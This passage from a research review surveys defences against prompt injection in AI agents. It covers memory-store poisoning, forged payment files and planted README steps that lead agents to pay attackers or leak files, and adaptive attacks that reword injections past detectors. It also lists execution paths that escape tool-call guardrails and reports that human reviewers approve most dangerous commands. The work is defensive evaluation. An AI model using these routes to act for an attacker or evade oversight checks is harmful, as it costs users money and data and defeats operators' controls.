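An action guardrail does not help either, because answering the user's question involves no forbidden tool call. If the user then acts on the answer, the harm happens outside the system. The attack success rate can also fail to capture this damage, because false memories may displace true ones without making the agent repeat the attacker's answer. Karunanidhi therefore measures how much of the original accuracy remains, which was 35% for the undefended store.

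Giving trust labels more weight in the ranking limited the attack but hid true answers that had arrived through untrusted channels. The number of answers lost depends on how much of the untrusted material is useful. In a further test, about 19% of the store was harmless untrusted material, and the heavier weight raised accuracy under attack from 31.7% to 70.0%. This result overstates the benefit of the defence, because none of the harmless material was needed to answer the questions, so hiding it also removed clutter. When all the true answers were untrusted, accuracy collapsed, but the agent said it did not know in 96.2% of its answers, which is better than inventing something. Karunanidhi estimates that if a tenth of an agent's useful evidence came from untrusted channels, the agent would lose about a tenth of the answers it could otherwise give.

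Karunanidhi concludes that no weight in this kind of ranking is usable. The argument is plausible, but the study tested only two settings besides zero. With a weight of 0.25 on trust and 0.50 on similarity, an untrusted memory would need a similarity lead of 0.35, slightly more than the 0.32 that the false memories had. That setting might have stopped this attack with less downside, although an attacker could probably make up the 0.03 difference by revising the wording.

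Karunanidhi proposes capping the share of retrieved memories that may be untrusted, so that they can neither dominate the results nor disappear from them, but has not built this. In the study, the store retrieved 15 memories per question, typically including all three that the attacker had planted, so a cap of three would have changed nothing. A cap of one would have removed two of the false memories, but the third could still have taken the only place left for an honest untrusted source.

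### Requests that hand authority to a document

Sometimes the user asks the agent to do whatever a document says. Both successful attacks on Randori, the agent built in the LLMbda language, exploited such a request with a forged payment file.

A metadata guardrail cannot tell the honest file from the forged one. Both have the same name, source and label, and both lead to one payment to an account that the user did not state. If *F* extracts only these facts, then

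*F*(honest file) = *F*(forged file),

and any fixed rule *g* returns the same verdict for both. It can block every such payment or allow every such payment. An account number from an approved list or from the user's own records would break the tie, but a new supplier's bill comes with neither.

Garby and colleagues report that four independently built systems fail on the same few AgentDojo cases, and they treat this as a limit of information-flow defences in general. But their evidence covers two kinds of case. The payment file attack succeeded against Randori and, in the CaMeL developers' own evaluation, against CaMeL. In the other case, which affected CaMeL, FIDES and TACIT (an agent that relies on Scala's type system), the agent repeats planted praise for a hotel. CaMeL failed because the agent quoted the hotel's reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's scoring code found the attacker's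 sentence in the answer. TACIT's only failure in 1,926 attack runs had the same cause.

The hotel case is content that the user asked to see, so counting it as a hijacking reflects the scoring code more than the agent's behavior. The payment case is a real loss of money that the agent's rules permitted. It occurs in several designs, which is good evidence that no single implementation is at fault. But all four systems were tested on the same small benchmark, so the results don't show how common such cases are.

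Whether the forged bill counts as an injection depends on the definition. Jacob and colleagues define an injection as input that makes the model deviate from its task, and an agent that pays the bill in the file has done its task. CaMeL's threat model also excludes this case. But if an injection is any instruction planted in content to make the agent act for an attacker, the forged bill qualifies, and AgentDojo counts it as a successful attack. A fair comparison of defences should report these cases separately, because omitting them hides a way to lose money and grouping them with other successful attacks wrongly suggests that an attacker broke the enforcement.

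Defences that train or modify the model have the same problem. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) describes a method that annotates text inside the model so that the model treats it as data. In every attack that still succeeded, a developer or user had explicitly told the model to follow steps in the data. The paper compares this to a web server that runs whatever code a visitor submits. Adding a prohibition did not reliably help. In six nearly identical tests, the model was told to follow a document's procedure but never produce a certain phrase, which the procedure called for. The results split four to two.

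Users routinely delegate in this way when they ask a coding agent to install a software project and the agent follows the instructions in the project's README file. According to *You Told Me to Do It* (2026), agents treat these instructions as part of the trusted task, and a planted step can make them leak private files. None of the 15 participants in the paper's user study detected the attack. The paper also tested 12 rule-based and six model-based defences, and neither group detected it reliably without too many false alarms. A README can also link to further pages whose instructions the agent follows, so the user may have given authority to documents they have never seen.

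A user can let a document decide some things but not others. *The Devil is in the Context* holds that the user's task and the governing policy still limit any authority given to a source. For a bill, a rule could let the file supply the amount up to a limit but require the account to match an earlier payment. For a README, it could allow the installation commands but no access to files outside the project. Such limits work best when the user can say beforehand what the document may decide. When the user cannot, the plan may end up with a branch for every tool, as CaMeL's did for the request to follow a file's instructions precisely.

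Refusing delegation altogether is simpler but rules out more legitimate tasks. Three of AgentDojo's 16 Banking tasks ask the agent to act on what a file says, and Randori cannot complete them if it may not endorse the file. Asking the user to confirm the account and the amount lets the agent complete these tasks, but a user who checks both against a genuine copy of the bill has done much of the work the agent was supposed to do.

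### Tools that do more than their names suggest

An approved tool can also do more than its name or description suggests, and a guardrail that checks only the call will allow the extra effects too. In 13 of 1,223 cases in MCPTox, a benchmark of malicious tool servers, the harmful call had the same tool name and arguments as the legitimate one, and COBRA could not distinguish them. Operators can vet each tool and run it with only the access it needs, but they have to vet it again whenever it changes, and they cannot inspect a server that somebody else runs.

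## What do the tests show, and what does the protection cost?

COBRA scored perfectly on STEER-Bench but missed attacks on MCPTox, so the STEER-Bench score alone would lead a reader to expect too much of the defence. An attack success rate of zero can have several causes, and only some of them give a reason to expect the next attack to fail.

### Where a zero comes from

A result of zero successful attacks is most reliable when it follows from the defence's design. CapLite's code rejects every recipient that the user has neither stated nor confirmed, so an attacker cannot get a stranger's address through by rewording an e-mail. Testing this defence mainly checks the code for bugs. The result covers only the property that the code enforces, which here is the choice of recipient.

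Other attack success rates of zero depend on the attacks staying the same. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a "Sanitizer", a language model that rewrites each tool result to remove planted instructions. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, it cut the attack success rate from 58% to zero. They then attacked it on the Slack suite in three stages, trying each harder stage only where the easier ones had failed. AgentDojo's own attacks never succeeded. Deceptive templates succeeded 12.5% of the time, and an attacker that knew the defence and revised its text over ten rounds raised the total to 30%.

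*AutoDojo* gives its attacker less information. The attacker is a language model that rewrites the injection and is told only whether each attempt succeeded, not which defence is running. On GPT-4o-mini, the detector PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but 28% of the adapted ones succeeded. Nasr and colleagues, whose automated attacker could also see the detectors' scores, got past PIGuard 71% of the time. Attack success rates therefore depend on the attacker as well as the defence.

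An agent that does almost nothing is hard to hijack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues added attacks to τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an injection detector reduced the attacks' success rate to zero. But even without attacks, the agent completed only 7% of its tasks with the detector on, compared with 52% with it off.

Knowledge of the benchmark can help too, as with FIDES, whose labels Costa and colleagues chose with a list of AgentDojo's attacks at hand.

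With recent models, there may be no successful attacks left for a defence to stop. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a July paper on a gateway that authorises tool calls from outside the agent's machine, used 20 pairs of tasks and attacks from the Banking suite. For two current models, the attack success rate was zero even without a defence. It was also zero with the gateway, which blocked seven calls that the attacks had led the models to make. Those blocked calls are better evidence that the gateway works than the attack success rate is.

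Even a genuine zero has a margin of error. If none of *n* independent attacks succeeds, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate for proportions, is

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96.

Garby and colleagues use this interval for Randori. In the 47 pairs where the plan already contained calls that could serve the attacker, no attack succeeded in 141 runs on two of the models. Those runs repeated the same 47 pairs three times, so *n* is 47 and the true success rate could be as high as 7.6%. The same reasoning applies to Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts against auto mode, which repeated 72 scenarios ten times each. The upper limit is 0.5% when counting attempts and 5.1% when counting scenarios. Both figures hold only if future attacks resemble the tested ones, and an attacker can choose attacks that don't.

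### A hotel review that counts as an attack

*AgentSentry* (2026), a paper on another defence, describes an AgentDojo travel task that shows how the scoring can go wrong. A user is dividing five days between Paris and London and wants the best-rated hotel in each city within a budget, and the cheapest way to split the days. The attacker has planted text in the hotel reviews to make the final answer recommend one particular hotel in glowing terms. The agent makes the same tool calls whether or not the attack works, so a guardrail on actions has nothing to block.

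AgentDojo's code counts the attack as successful if the agent's answer contains the attacker's wording. An agent that picks the right hotels but accurately quotes a review containing that wording is therefore counted as hijacked. This happened to CaMeL and to TACIT, the agent presented in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026). Text matching could also miss a hijacked agent that praised the hotel in different words.

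Bhagwatkar and colleagues found further faults in how AgentDojo measures utility. Some injections replace information the task needs, such as the items and amounts on a bill, so even an agent that ignores the attack cannot finish. In one Slack task, the code requires the recipient to have exactly one new message, so an agent that sends the right summary and then a second message fails. After the researchers corrected such cases, the share of tasks that an undefended GPT-4o agent completed under attack rose from 61% to 72%. Faults in the benchmark therefore caused part of the utility loss that earlier papers attributed to attacks.

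An average over tasks can also hide which tasks are riskiest. *AutoDojo* found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the content determine the action than when the user named it. Most defences will therefore look better on a benchmark with few requests of the first kind.

### What an adaptive test should vary

Five defences kept the success rate of *AutoDojo*'s fixed attacks near zero on GPT-4o-mini, but only Progent also resisted the adapted attacks. This is good evidence that rewording alone does not get past Progent's rules. But *AutoDojo* changes only the text of an attack, not the attacker's goal or the place where the text appears. In Xu and colleagues' comparison of 15 models, hundreds of ordinary attacks succeeded against Progent because its rules were too loose.

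Adaptive tests of policy-based guardrails are rare. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) counts only one published example, which tried a single attack template against Progent. Progent also withstood the attack. The count leaves out *AutoDojo*, but including it would not raise the number much.

More varied wording would not be enough. Help Net Security reports that RL-Hammer, one of the two attack tools in the PIPETTE study, met its own requirement for variety by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PIPETTE instead rewards an attack for using a new technique. For a guardrail that decides from metadata, an attacker looking for a new technique would try to change the facts behind the decision:

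- Labels: the test should deliver the same false address through an outsider's e-mail, a colleague's forwarded message, a summary and a saved memory.
- Branches: it should give false answers at each condition in the plan and record the worst outcome, as STEER-Bench begins to do.
- Permitted values: it should look for the most harmful date, amount or known recipient that the rules allow.
- History: it should cause the events that unlock or block later actions, such as a small payment that makes the attacker one of last week's senders.

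The last two need a different score. Most benchmarks count an attack that stays within the rules as unsuccessful, even if it costs the user money, so the test should record the loss as well as whether the attack broke a rule.

A good test would also start from an agent that the attacker already controls, as the tests of Elba and Sapien did. Otherwise, as *aiAuthZ* found, a model that resists injection attempts too few harmful actions to test the guardrail.

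### Which requirements exact rules can enforce

Most safety tests do not state the rules they expect an agent to follow. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, April 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for agents. Of these, 61% gave the agent no safety or security rules, and another 24% gave only goals with undefined terms, such as an instruction to refuse anything "unsafe". Seven had rules precise enough to check, and two of those wrote the rules separately for each task.

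Hong and colleagues then asked which precise requirements ordinary code could enforce. They used an airline-service policy from τ²-Bench, an in-car assistant policy from CAR-bench, and a medical-records policy that language models had written for MedAgentBench. Of 126 requirements on the agent's behaviour, 93 (74%) were enforceable. Simple measures were enough for 88 of those, mostly checking a call's arguments against a database before running it. The other five needed information-flow control or rules about the order of calls.

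The rest fell into four groups: style, not making things up, following a conversational procedure, and judgements that need common sense. For example, one airline rule forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code cannot reliably detect an explicit request. It could block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but that would be a different rule and worse for customers.

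For the main experiment, they ran each agent with and without the checks. The rules were in the agent's prompt both times.

| Benchmark | Model | Tasks with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench, airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
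| MedAgentBench | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench, hostile users | GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

With the checks on, violations necessarily fell to zero, because the code that blocks forbidden calls is the same code that counts them when the checks are off. The utility figures are more informative. Agents finished more tasks with the checks on, and the gains are statistically significant on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench, but those on τ²-Bench, with only 50 tasks, could be chance. Agents may have finished more tasks because a blocked agent received an explanation and could try again.

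These results seem to contradict the AgentDojo tests, where CaMeL's policies cut completed tasks by almost half, but this is probably because the tasks differ. An airline agent that cancels a flight the customer has already taken fails the task anyway, so blocking the call doesn't reduce the number of completed tasks. In AgentDojo, the user often wants something the policy forbids, such as a payment based on a file that a stranger may have written. The strict list of approved payees in *aiAuthZ* had this problem. It blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee, which lowered utility without an attack from 100% to 80%. The test must have been very small for one task to make that much difference, but the problem still matters because every user eventually needs to pay someone new.

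*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* also reports little loss in performance. On the customer-service tasks in τ²-Bench, three models completed about 1 to 4 percentage points more when they wrote type-checked programs than when they made ordinary tool calls. On a set of programming tasks, the one model tested dropped from 43.3% to 41.7%.

A defense can also use more tokens and time, which the share of completed tasks doesn't measure. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. On the Banking and Slack attack runs, CaMeL took two and a half times as long as their Sanitizer.

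Hong and colleagues' attack tests used customers who lied to the agent, not instructions planted in documents. An exact check should work the same way in both cases, as long as the attacker cannot influence the facts it compares. One of their checks may not meet that condition, because the agent supplies the user ID that the code compares with the ticket's owner before cancelling a ticket. The check catches accidental mix-ups, but an agent under an attacker's influence could supply the owner's ID unless another rule ties the ID to the customer's login. The gateway that Akidau and colleagues describe does this.

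### Which actions reach a check at all

AgentDojo's agents can act only through its simulated tools, so a guardrail on tool calls checks every action they take. But a coding agent can also run a script that opens its own network connection, which is not itself a tool call. In November, Toyoda and colleagues published guardscope, a framework that measures how many of an agent's actions a control checks.

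They list 15 paths from a model's decision to an effect on the outside world and eight set-ups, one of them with no control at all. By their analysis, a gateway in front of web-based tool servers always checks one of the 15 paths. If local tool servers also go through the gateway, it checks three. The agent's own permission system checks five, and so does a policy engine inside the agent's process. A control in the operating system's kernel, which handles every program's requests to open files or connections, could check 13. Five paths escape every control outside the kernel:

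- operations that the agent's own process performs directly
- traffic through a helper program on the same machine
- jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler
- background processes that keep running after the call that started them
- requests that a tool server sends back to the agent

The researchers replayed 15 fixed actions while a separate sensor recorded what happened in the kernel. Seven of the actions were tool calls. The other eight included writing files, starting programs, opening network connections and reading credentials. A gateway combined with the agent's permission system checked all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions. ActPlane, a kernel-level control, checked seven of the other eight actions and none of the tool calls. It missed one network message because of a documented gap. Used together, the two would have missed only that message.

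A kernel-level control cannot replace the others, because it receives file paths and network addresses but not the tool's name or the user's session. It could block a connection to an unknown server, but it could not apply a rule that depends on whether an e-mail's recipient came from the user or a web page.

The replay covered only four of the 15 paths, so the findings on the other 11 rest on analysis. It used no language model and does not measure how often an attacker could get an agent to use an unchecked path. "Checked" means only that an action went through a control, which may still have made the wrong decision. Most of these paths don't exist for an assistant that can only search and send mail, but an agent with command-line access may have many of them. In that case, a proof about tool calls covers only part of what the agent can do.

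### What people catch when an agent asks

Many of these designs, including CapLite, PRUDENTIA and RTBAS, leave the decision to the user when their rules don't determine whether to allow an action. The security of that action then depends on the user's attention.

Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of permission requests, and in August it put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. Anthropic therefore ran a controlled study with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

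The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that it had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. The testers also got worse during a session, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

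The design supports the claim that people miss dangerous commands among routine ones, but several things limit the comparison. The testers had no work of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than people protecting a real project. Anthropic sells the classifier and designed the study. The study also does not report false-alarm rates for the testers or the classifier, and a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100%. The classifier rarely blocked harmless actions in its March tests, which suggests that it does not reject commands indiscriminately.

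If a share *a* of attacks reaches a confirmation request and the user catches a share *h* of those, the share that succeeds is

*a* × (1 − *h*).

With *h* at 13.6%, confirmation would stop about one attack in seven. Most published tests assume a different value. Zhong and colleagues refused every confirmation request when they tested RTBAS, which gives the best possible security and the worst utility. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of Progent's rules, which is much closer to how the testers behaved. Reporting results for both extremes would show how much of a guardrail's security depends on the user.

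The 13.6% figure applies to shell commands, and other questions may be easier for users to answer. A user probably knows their manager's address better than the effect of an unfamiliar command, though an attacker could choose an address that looks almost right. Nobody has run a comparable study on recipients or on labels that show where a value came from.

Asking users for approval less often should help. Besides the decline over a session, Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections were surely about the approach, not safety, but they show that users read plans more critically. This favours designs that plan first, because the user can review the whole plan before the agent has read any of the attacker's text. But the agent still has to ask again about a value it finds later, such as an account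 number in a bill.

Too many requests for approval can also lead users to remove the guardrail. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

### What vendors have released

Some commercial products already apply rules to individual tool calls. Toyoda and colleagues describe two from Microsoft: Agent Governance Toolkit, which makes a deterministic policy decision on every tool call, and Agent 365, which sends calls to registered tool servers through a gateway that enforces policy. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* cites a similar Amazon product, Bedrock AgentCore Policy. Gateways are the largest group in Toyoda and colleagues' classification of existing systems, which is based mostly on documentation rather than tests.

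Label tracking is less mature. Microsoft's experimental release of FIDES makes it available to developers without showing how many use it.

It is unclear whether any commercial product uses a plan-first design. Chrome and Claude Code do not, because Chrome's planner and Claude Code's main model both read untrusted text as they work. Both products instead have a second model judge actions without seeing that text, and this approach is spreading. In October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.
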